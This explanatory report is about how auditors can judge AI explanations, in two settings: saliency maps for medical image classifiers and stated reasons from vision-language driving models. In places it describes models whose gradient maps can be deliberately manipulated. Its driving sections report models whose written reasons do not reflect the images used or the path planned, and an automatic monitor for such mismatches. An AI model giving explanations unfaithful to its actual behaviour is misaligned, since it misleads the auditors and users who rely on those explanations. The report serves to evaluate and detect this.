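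Next, the auditor can compare methods that work differently, such as Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion. The ripple can change a pixel's gradient by 10 but its occlusion score by at most 0.002. Occlusion can still mislead, because a model could behave differently on images with grey squares, which don't appear in normal use. Baniecki and Biecek describe an experiment in which an altered image changed the guided backpropagation map, while the average of three other methods stayed closer to the original.

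Disagreement between methods is weak evidence of manipulation on its own, because methods often disagree about models that nobody has manipulated. But if the same three methods usually correlate at about 0.5 on similar models and at 0.1 on this one, the supplier should explain why. Agreement is also weak evidence that a model hasn't been manipulated, as the models with misleading gradients show. If the methods point to different cues, the auditor will learn more from an intervention test on each cue than from a fourth method.

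Finally, the auditor can make small, harmless changes to the image, such as shifting it by one pixel or adding noise as faint as the scanner's own. If the network's output stays almost the same but the map changes completely, the map is not usable as evidence. This can happen without tampering, since an ordinary network's gradients can change sharply between nearly identical images. A submitted image that behaves this way is more suspicious if comparable images from the hospital's archive don't. A stable map can still be wrong, since faint noise would also hardly change the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

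## Checking whether maps help reviewers catch wrong predictions

Developers often show a heat map beside each prediction, hoping that reviewers will notice when the model relied on the wrong part of the image. This works only if the maps of wrong predictions look different from those of correct ones and reviewers act on the difference. Researchers can compare the maps with software alone, but they need experiments with clinicians to find out what reviewers do.

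### Maps against radiologists' marks

Saporta and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark for comparing maps with experts, using chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Some radiologists outlined each finding, and others marked the single point that best represented it. A radiologist's point counts as a hit if it falls inside the outline. The same rule applies to the point where a map has its highest value.

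*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports this comparison on 520 findings. The radiologists' hit rate was 0.888, compared with 0.575 for Grad-CAM on a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and 0.381 on a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

Hit rates varied widely between findings, which the averages don't show. For the convolutional network, the hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data, and 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi. The size and shape of the findings probably explain much of this difference. The network's map has only 10 by 10 cells. An enlarged heart fills many of them, while the thickened lining is often a thin strip.

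Chapagai and colleagues cite Arun and colleagues (2021), among others, for evidence that several mapping methods fail tests of localisation, robustness and repeatability. If a method isn't repeatable, its maps can change when the developer trains the same kind of network again, so a radiologist who has learned to read one version's maps may have to learn to read the new ones after an update.

An auditor still can't judge from hit rates whether maps expose errors, because every finding in the benchmark was really there. A false alarm has no lesion for an expert to outline, so testing maps on false alarms requires a measure that doesn't depend on an outline.

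### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues trained both networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them on 25,554 other images from the NIH, Stanford and the two Hanoi hospitals. Each pairing of an X-ray with one of 12 possible findings counted as a decision, which made 303,768 decisions per model. The team used "flag" to mean a decision that a finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the model and site.

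Their measure of whether a map looks sensible is its concentration on the chest:

E = (share of the map's total inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest region covers half the image and contains 80% of the map's total, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. An evenly coloured map has an E of 1.

They compared this with the model's margin, which requires no map. If p is the model's probability for a finding and t is the threshold for flagging it, then

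margin = log(p/(1 − p)) − log(t/(1 − t))

With p = 0.6 and t = 0.3, the margin is 0.41 + 0.85, or about 1.25. A large margin means the model was confident.

The table gives AUCs for the convolutional network's flags. The AUC measures how well a score ranks correct flags above wrong ones, and 0.5 is chance. For the last column, the team fitted an error detector on NIH patients, with and without the map's concentration as an input. Its other inputs were the margin and how well the model's outputs agreed for an image and its mirror image.

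| Site | Concentration on the chest | Margin | Change from adding the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the vision transformer, the concentration scored between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it to the detector gained at most 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. The margin was clearly the better of the two signals, though it is not strong either.

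This is because the maps' typical values were similar for correct and wrong flags. For the convolutional network, the median concentration was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both. The maps for wrong flags usually had their colour on the chest too.

In Hanoi, the map carried some information about the convolutional network's errors, but adding it made the detector worse. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right. LIME and SHAP showed the same change between the two sites, so the change can't be due to Grad-CAM alone.

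Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings, because within a single finding, concentration was close to chance at separating correct flags from wrong ones at both sites. Suppose enlarged hearts produce concentrated maps and pneumonias produce scattered ones. If a hospital's heart flags are mostly right and its pneumonia flags mostly wrong, a concentrated map will seem to indicate a correct flag there, even though it doesn't help reviewers tell which heart flags are right.

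A hospital might use either score to decide which flags to review. In Hanoi, keeping the half of the convolutional network's flags with the largest margins cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing by map raised the share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

The maps did better on missed findings. When the team refitted the detector with labels from the new site, adding the map improved detection of missed findings at Stanford by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for the convolutional network. This analysis was exploratory. The useful weights also differed between sites, so a hospital would need its own labelled cases to benefit.

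Chapagai and colleagues would rather use such cases to reset the thresholds. With thresholds chosen at the NIH, the convolutional network caught 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs there but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients fairly well (AUC 0.83), so a lower threshold would have caught many of the missed cases.

The study is strong evidence against an automatic check of this kind, but weaker evidence about careful human readers, whom it didn't test. Both networks' maps passed the randomisation test, so the poor result wasn't caused by maps that didn't depend on the model. But concentration on the chest is a crude summary of a map. A radiologist might notice that the colour is on the left lung when the shadow is on the right, and E can't detect this. The NIH labels also came from written reports, so some of the flags counted as wrong in that data were probably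 right.

### Why the class activation map repeats the score

For many convolutional networks, there is also a mathematical reason not to treat the map as a second opinion. DenseNet-121 is one of them. Its last convolutional layer produces feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each with N cells. The network averages each feature map, multiplies the averages by the weights for a class, and adds a constant b:

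S = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵤ Aₖ(u)

Here S is the class score and u runs over the cells. The class activation map applies the same weights cell by cell, without averaging:

M(u) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u)

Adding up the map over all cells and changing the order of the sums gives

Σᵤ M(u) = Σₖ wₖ Σᵤ Aₖ(u) = N × (S − b)

The map's values therefore add up to the class score, apart from two constants. For such a network, Grad-CAM produces the same map M, divided by N and with negative values set to zero. This is because the gradient of S with respect to any cell of Aₖ is wₖ/N, so Grad-CAM's weight αₖ is also wₖ/N.

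A small example has four cells and two feature maps, with weights 2 and −1 and b = −1:

- A₁ = (3, 1, 0, 0), with an average of 1
- A₂ = (0, 2, 0, 2), with an average of 1
- S = −1 + 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0
- M = (6, 0, 0, −2), with a total of 4

The formula also gives 4 × (0 + 1) = 4. If we reverse the order of the cells in both feature maps, M becomes (−2, 0, 0, 6). The peak moves to the other end of the image, but the total and the score stay the same.

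Suppose the network responds to an old scar as if it were a tumour. The map's cells over the scar get high values, which both raise the score and brighten that part of the map. A reader who takes the bright patch as confirmation of the high score is counting the same evidence twice. Display software can make this harder to notice because it often stretches each map to the full range of colours, so even a weak score can come with a vivid map.

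Despite the identity, the position of the colour can provide information that the score doesn't. In the example, the position changed while the score stayed the same, and among real flags Chapagai and colleagues found almost no correlation between concentration and margin. Position could therefore have helped to identify errors, and only the experiment showed that it helped very little. The identity doesn't apply to ViT-B/16, which has no averaging step at the end, but its maps were no better for identifying wrong flags.

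### Help with diagnosis and help with errors

Studies of clinicians usually report overall accuracy, which can rise while readers get worse at catching the model's mistakes. If the model is right in a share a of cases,

overall accuracy = a × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

In this invented example, a map makes readers more willing to agree with the model:

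| | Model right | Model wrong | Overall, model right in 90% of cases | Overall, model right in 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Prediction and map | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.885 | 0.69 |

A map that seems to help at a hospital where the model works well does harm at one where the model relies on a cue that no longer predicts the disease. An auditor who receives a reader study should ask for readers' accuracy on the cases the model got wrong, and for a comparison with readers who saw the prediction without the map. Without that comparison, the auditor would attribute the prediction's effects to the map.

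Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the model's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map added. Most of the gain therefore came from the prediction, which is why the map should be compared with the prediction alone. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in their review of 51 studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

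The gain of 0.8 percentage points at the last step, when surgeons saw the map, was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, there were 875 readings at each stage, so the net gain was seven correct readings. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse. The net gain could also have come from looking at the scan again, since surgeons had already read it before they saw the map.

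Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless count this among 23 studies with a positive effect on decisions, and cite the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. Their totals therefore can't be read as the number of studies in which an explanation helped:

| What the studies measured | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions and accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
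| Safety, such as resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

The safety row is the most relevant to auditors, and it has by far the fewest studies. The quality of the evidence is also a problem, since 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians and the review rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

### When the model is wrong

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a faulty model in a randomised survey of 457 clinicians, published in *JAMA* in 2023. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested using explanations to reduce the harm from biased models, but that nobody had established whether they worked.

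*Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* (Gotkine, 2023) describes a study in which each clinician read nine case descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (AHRQ PSNet, 2024) reports that each clinician saw six predictions from an AI model and was randomly assigned to see them with or without explanations.

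Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they had an ordinary model's predictions and explanations. Because the baseline was clinicians without AI, this doesn't show what the explanations added. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. This discouraging result bears more directly on whether explanations protect patients.

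Ud Din and colleagues report similar results from other settings. In a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so a poor mapping method is less likely to explain the result. In a smaller study, ten clinicians went along with the AI in 86% of cases even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases it got wrong. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

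In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians made better diagnoses with a simple display than with displays that added maps of the tumour's location and more information about confidence. In August 2026, HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reported a *Nature Medicine* study in which clinicians also did best with the prediction alone. Showing an explanation before people had formed their own view increased their reliance on the AI.

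Sometimes readers ignore the display. Ud Din and colleagues describe a hospital that used a model with Grad-CAM maps in its emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the 45 physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Another system, for grading narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound, did improve diagnosis across three centres. Two small studies, with nine and four readers, also reported better accuracy with attribution maps, but the review rates both at high risk of bias.

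### A trial in which annotations helped

The most substantial evidence in favour of visual explanations comes from *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees from ten countries looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance and confidence, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

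*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports figures from what appears to be the same trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who is right 80% of the time unaided would then be right about 88% of the time.

The factor of 1.84 compares annotated advice with no AI, and only for cases in which the advice was correct, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself. The better evidence for the annotations is that participants rejected correct advice less often when they had them, though this isn't the same as noticing when the model is wrong. An annotation can also help by pointing to a small bleed that a tired reader would miss, even if it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

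The trial's main conclusion is that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. This result depends partly on how often the advice was right, which Yesil gives as 80%, or 40 of the 50 scans. At that rate, a reader who rejects 10% of correct advice and accepts 30% of wrong advice would make four mistakes by rejecting advice and three by accepting it. If the model were right on only half the scans, the same reader would average 2.5 mistakes from rejecting advice and 7.5 from accepting it. A model that fails at a new hospital would be closer to the second case.

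Other studies also suggest that doctors often make too little use of AI when it is right. *Calibrating Reliance* reports experiments with over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and spinal X-rays. AI advice raised average accuracy by two percentage points, and participants ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, which resembles double counting a score and its map.

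Less experienced readers may gain the most. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians X-rays with diagnostic advice. Doctors in internal and emergency medicine may benefit especially, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. All of the advice was correct, so the experiment didn't test whether those doctors would spot a mistake. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* also describes a larger benefit for less experienced readers in breast imaging, and reports one researcher's warning that a confident algorithm can make an error more persuasive.

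### Trust and the type of explanation

Explanations are often promoted as a way to increase trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, reports that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven imaging studies. But an auditor should want trust to fall when the model is wrong, and a questionnaire that measures only whether trust increased can't detect that.

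Confidence has the same weakness. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied a model that estimates the age of a fetus from images and uses typical examples to explain its estimates. Participants made estimates alone, then with the model's prediction, and then with the explanation too. The explanation didn't significantly change reliance or reported trust, but confidence rose across the three stages. Some of that rise may have come from repeating the task. Among participants who found the explanations helpful, confidence ratings moved away from the middle of the scale in both directions, possibly because they were using the explanations to judge individual cases.

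Ud Din and colleagues think that explanations based on examples are more promising than heat maps. The two studies with positive safety results both changed how clinicians worked. One showed similar past cases instead of a map, and the other presented arguments for and against a diagnosis, but they had only 16 and 10 clinicians. The largest study in favour of examples had 118 participants, but they weren't medical experts, so it's unclear whether the results apply to radiologists.

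Written explanations have mixed results. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, some with one of three types of explanation and some with none. Both the AI and its explanations were sometimes wrong, and written explanations led participants to rely too much on the AI.

A more recent study of language models in radiology, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), had a better result. LMU Klinikum (2026) reports that the models helped most when they explained their reasoning step by step. But *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* adds that a list of possible diagnoses made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors know that format well.

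Surgeons seem to prefer a certainty score to an attribution map. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons a frame from pituitary surgery with several kinds of added information. When asked whether each display showed how accurate the prediction was, the surgeons rated the certainty score 4.38 out of 5 on average and the attribution map 3.53. The displays were mock-ups, so the survey measured preferences, not performance. The preference fits the results of Chapagai and colleagues, in which the models' margins separated right flags from wrong ones better than the maps did.

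## Judging explanations from driving systems

Nobody reviews a driving model's output before the car acts on it, so people mostly use its explanations before approval or after something has gone wrong. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, say that passengers, insurers, police and developers, among others, need to know what triggered a manoeuvre. An explanation that fits the scene but not the actual trigger could lead any of them to investigate the wrong fault.

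### Attention maps on steering networks

Kim and Canny trained a network to turn images from one front camera into a steering angle. The network divides each image into 200 cells and gives each cell a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies each cell's features by its weight before calculating the angle. The weights form an attention map, which is not a post-hoc explanation because the network uses the weights to steer.

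A highlighted cell in an attention map may have no effect on the output, since later layers may not use what it passes on. Kim and Canny's network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. To find out which highlighted areas mattered, the researchers grouped the areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. On two datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs made no real difference, and the researchers removed them from the maps.

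The paper calls these blobs "spurious", but they are not spurious cues, because the network did not rely on them to steer. The map was misleading when it highlighted a bush, but the steering was fine. A bush that remained after filtering would be more worrying, since it would have affected the steering. The filter could also remove too much. If the left and right lane markings carry the same information, blacking out either one may change the steering little, and both would disappear from the map.

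*Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) describes a later driving network with sparser maps that usually look plausible. It also shows scenes where the maps miss an important cue, and acknowledges that the map may have failed to explain the driving correctly. An auditor who sees such a map can't tell whether the network overlooked the cue or used it without the map showing it.

### How a network can learn to brake from a brake light

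Most steering networks learn from recordings of human drivers, a method called imitation learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the method's main weakness with a hypothetical car. The camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on.

An ordinary test would miss this. Suppose that in a one-minute recording at ten frames per second, the driver brakes once, for three seconds. The light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal and goes off one frame after the driver releases it. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong on two of the 600 frames, so it is 99.7% accurate. But a car that follows the rule will never brake, because the light can't come on until the car has braked.

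In medical imaging, a cue usually fails when the model moves to another hospital, but a driving model can fail on the roads it was trained on, just because it has replaced the human driver whose actions produced the cue.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games by adding the player's previous action to the input. In Pong, a network given this information predicted the expert's moves better than one without it, but played worse. They also reproduce results from another team's driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's recent path was better at predicting held-out human driving, but drove about half as far as one without it (145 against 269). It also had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

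*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies this "copycat" behaviour, in which a network repeats its last action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes another version, the "inertia problem", in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. According to that paper, each version has needed either its own fix or a resource-intensive general one that repeatedly asks the expert what to do, and nobody has solved the problem as a whole.

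A driving network may be relying on the car's speed or past positions even when its attention map highlights the road ahead. These inputs often enter the network as numbers, so they have no pixels to highlight. The attention weights must still add up to 1, so some part of the image is highlighted even when speed decides the outcome. Kim and Canny's network also had a memory of earlier frames that affected its steering, and the map of the current frame doesn't show what that memory contributed. If a network works out the car's speed by comparing successive images, it uses the movement of the road surface, so even a perfectly faithful map would highlight the road.

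Auditors learn more by holding the image fixed and changing the speed or the recorded path. If a stationary car's planned path depends on the recorded speed but hardly on the traffic light's color, the network has probably learned the shortcut.

### Written reasons and the missing image

Developers now often explain driving decisions with sentences instead of heatmaps. A vision-language model can output "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing", which names an object and its effect. This is more specific than a patch of colour, and people can check it against the video. But a model can produce such a sentence without using the video.

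In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models on DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 question-answer pairs. They used 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of damaged image, and no image at all. In the last setting, the models received a black picture with the usual question. GPT-4o's answers to open-ended planning questions still scored 73.2 out of 100 with an automatic grader, compared with 75.8 when it had the real images.

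The grader gives higher scores to good explanations, so accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a cleaner measure. These percentages show accuracy on questions about how a nearby object is moving. Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
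| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

Suppose an auditor asks GPT-4o 200 such questions and gets the same percentages. The model answers 118 correctly with images and 119 without them, so the images have added nothing to its accuracy. An auditor who tested it only with images might conclude that it recognizes what is happening on the road, because 118 is 51 more than guessing would give.

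The auditor should then compare the two sets of answers question by question, because similar totals can hide changes. The images might have corrected 30 answers and spoiled 31, which would mean the model uses them, though badly. If almost every answer is the same, the model is probably answering from the text.

The written reasons need the same comparison. When the model is given a black picture, any visual detail in its reason, such as "the car's front is facing left", is invented. Suppose such details appear in 80% of the reasons given with real images and 75% of those given with black pictures. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the model had an image by only 80/75, or about 1.07. The detail makes the explanation more convincing to a reader but provides almost no evidence that the model used an image.

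Blind answers can beat guessing because the question contains clues. It gives the object's coordinates and the camera that recorded it, and a car in the rear camera's view is likely to be moving in certain ways. A model can also beat guessing by always choosing the most common answer. In DriveLM, the dataset from which Xie and colleagues drew their questions, about 78.6% of the answers about the car's own future behaviour were "going straight". They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, so this strategy is unlikely to explain the blind scores in the table.

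The last three rows show that some models scored much lower without the image. This suggests they had been using it, but the drop could also occur because a black picture is an unusual input or because declining to answer counts as wrong. An auditor could test the models again with pictures of unrelated streets. If the answers and reasons stay the same, the case against the explanation is much stronger.

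### Changing the weather and the wording

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. Many questions asked for a decision, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They also made foggy, rainy and snowy copies of clear scenes and added "not" to the questions.

| Model | Weather questions correct | Junction questions correct | Answers that changed with the weather | Negated weather questions correct |
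|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 63.7 | 13.4 | 36.6 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 71.1 | 39.3 | 48.6 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 73.5 | 28.1 | 43.2 |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3 | 73.5 | 32.6 | 44.2 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 80.2 | 27.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 78.9 | 34.2 | 73.4 |

The negation results are the clearest. A model with 78.3% accuracy that always ignored the word "not" would answer 21.7% of the negated questions correctly. LLaVA-OV answered 44.2% correctly, so the word affected some of its answers. Only Qwen2.5-VL scored clearly above chance, and even its score fell to 56.8% on a separate set of junction questions. A sentence that gives a reason for not stopping is therefore weak evidence unless the developer has shown that the model handles negation.

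The weather column is harder to interpret because it counts every changed answer, whether or not the change was correct. Fog should change the answer about headlights but not the answer about whether the road has a junction. PaliGemma changed its answers most often, but it was wrong on a third of the original questions. Moondream's rate of 13.4% looks too low, especially as it answered "yes" far too often. It was right on 76.0% of the questions where the answer was yes and 46.5% of those where it was no.

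All six models did better on night scenes than on clear-day scenes. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the models exploit a link between darkness and the answer "yes", because drivers need headlights and lower speeds at night. That can't be the whole explanation, since SmolVLM tended to answer "no" and also did better at night.

The main paper describes the results of the no-image test in words. Models often gave confident driving advice instead of pointing out that they had no image to base it on. This agrees with DriveBench, whose accuracy figures are the better evidence.

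### Are these the wrong models to test?

A developer could fairly object that none of these models was driving a car. Most are general-purpose models, those in DriveBench are at least two years old, and the six in the 2026 study have 2 to 8 billion parameters. The evidence from larger and newer models is mixed.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied models with under 4 billion parameters because the computers in vehicles can't run much larger ones. They used pairs of simulated images that differed in one respect, such as the presence of a pedestrian, and checked whether that difference was detectable in the models' internal activity. Sometimes it was, but the model still answered wrongly. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to detect something, and a car could steer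 around a pedestrian that its written explanation doesn't mention.

Newer models do make some use of the picture. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on images with added glare, fog, blur and lens obstructions. On questions about objects in street scenes, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%. On questions from French driving theory tests, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 percentage points. Models can probably answer many theory questions from knowledge of traffic rules, so an auditor should run the no-image test on each type of question separately.

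The most important part of the objection is that answering questions is a different task from driving. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), GPT-4o received a driving scene with false information in the accompanying text. It correctly described the car as moving straight in its lane, but planned a path that followed the false text. The paper concludes that such models plan from shortcuts in the text and that their stated reasoning is a by-product. Auditors therefore need to test the path itself, since a correct description of the road can accompany a path that isn't based on it.

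### Does the stated reason control the path?

Vision-language-action models output both an explanation and a planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one from the chipmaker NVIDIA that writes a short explanation linking a cause to a decision, then plans about six seconds of driving. NVIDIA intends the explanation to shape the path, and rewarded the model in training when the two agreed. NVIDIA reports that this improved consistency by 37%. If that is a relative gain, consistency could have risen from 50% to 68.5% or from 70% to 96%, so an auditor can't determine from this figure how many mismatches remain.

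Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5 and two other models. They kept the camera images fixed, changed the model's written reason and measured how far the planned path moved. In one edit, "nudge left" because of a stopped truck on the right became "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. Since any change of wording can move the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

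effect of an edit = movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase

The table gives the average movement in metres, how far the path moved when the team blanked the cameras, and how often a path ended on the side named in the original reason.

| Model | False reason | Reason deleted | Cameras blanked | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.261 | 0.667 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
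| ORION | −0.018 | 0.178 | 2.41 | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.483 | 0.219 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.639 | 0.005 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its stated reason, but deleting the reason affected the path more than reversing the reason did. The reason and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images and route instructions. An auditor who checked only for agreement would rate AutoVLA well, even though the content of its reasons has little effect on its driving.

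Alpamayo-1.5 has almost the opposite problem. A false reason moved its path by 0.64 metres, so the text has some influence. That is a substantial shift for a car passing a parked truck, and about a fifth of the shift caused by blanking all the cameras, which is a drastic change. However, deleting the reason moved the path no more than rewording it did, and when its text included a direction, the path went that way in only 46% of cases.

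That last figure may be too harsh. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) warn in *Drive the Thoughts* that a bend in the road can look like a lane change if the analyst ignores the lane. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, the lane shifts about 3.6 metres left over 60 metres. A car that correctly moves one metre right within its lane still ends up 2.6 metres left of its original heading. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended, so they may have counted some correct moves as contradictions. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart on one dataset, which suggests larger turns that a bend is less likely to hide.

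Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by checking 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's reasons by hand in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They rejected 50 reasons as unreliable, 43 of them at least partly because they didn't fit the scene. One was to keep distance from a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 74 matched the car's planned path, so 49% of the original 150 passed both checks. The team chose scenes for variety, so this isn't the rate for ordinary driving, and one person labelled most of the examples.

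Reasons for lane changes were much less reliable (16 of 42) than reasons for keeping to a lane (61 of 75). An auditor who sampled an hour of motorway driving would mostly see the car keeping to its lane, which is the easier case.

The reasons do respond to what is in the picture. When Manalu and colleagues edited a video to erase the object a model had named, the model's new reason no longer mentioned it. This is better than one would expect from the no-image tests of general models. But the new path didn't always follow the new reason, and the paper gives examples of this without reporting how often it happened.

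Other tests give conflicting results on how much Alpamayo-1.5's reasons affect its driving. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasons with contradictory ones and found no change in the path, but they tested only one scene. Yu and colleagues cite a simulator study, VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasons do shape its actions while ORION's do not. This agrees with the results of Manalu and colleagues, who tested the Alpamayo models on 349 driving events. These two studies together are stronger evidence than the single-scene test.

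Chembu and colleagues also compared 13 models' accuracy on questions about causes in traffic with the accuracy of their paths, and found almost no correlation (−0.1). Thirteen models are too few to exclude a moderate relationship. Still, a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Alpamayo-1.5 had one of the lower path errors but answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for the general model it was built on. Some of that gap may come from answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors.

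A mismatch between reason and path can still be a useful warning. In the cases Yu and colleagues checked where the reason was reliable, 27% of the paths that didn't match the reason were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that did. Their automatic monitor flagged most of the unsafe mismatches, but it also raised many false alarms. It can't catch an unsafe path that matches its reason.

Two recent proposals try to build in a connection between a driving system's stated reasons and its planned path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes the reasons for its training data from the internal record of a rule-based planner, so each reason reflects the constraints and safety checks that produced the path. The training examples are therefore accurate, but a network that learns from them could still learn to write the reason and plan the path separately. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) instead uses facts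 stated by a vision-language model to remove or shorten a separate planner's candidate paths, which makes each effect of the text traceable. One of its rules, a limit on how far the car may advance, helped mainly in scenes where the planner was already failing and made the driving worse in others, so a stated reason can control the car and still harm its driving.

### Cars on the road and their screens

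These studies used recorded drives, simulators and question sets, and none tested the explanations given by a car on sale. NVIDIA drove a vehicle with Alpamayo-R1 in a city and reports that the model responded within 99 milliseconds, but speed and successful driving don't show that its reasons were faithful. A manufacturer that adapts an open model such as Alpamayo-1.5 may change how the text and the path are connected, so it would have to repeat the tests on its own version.

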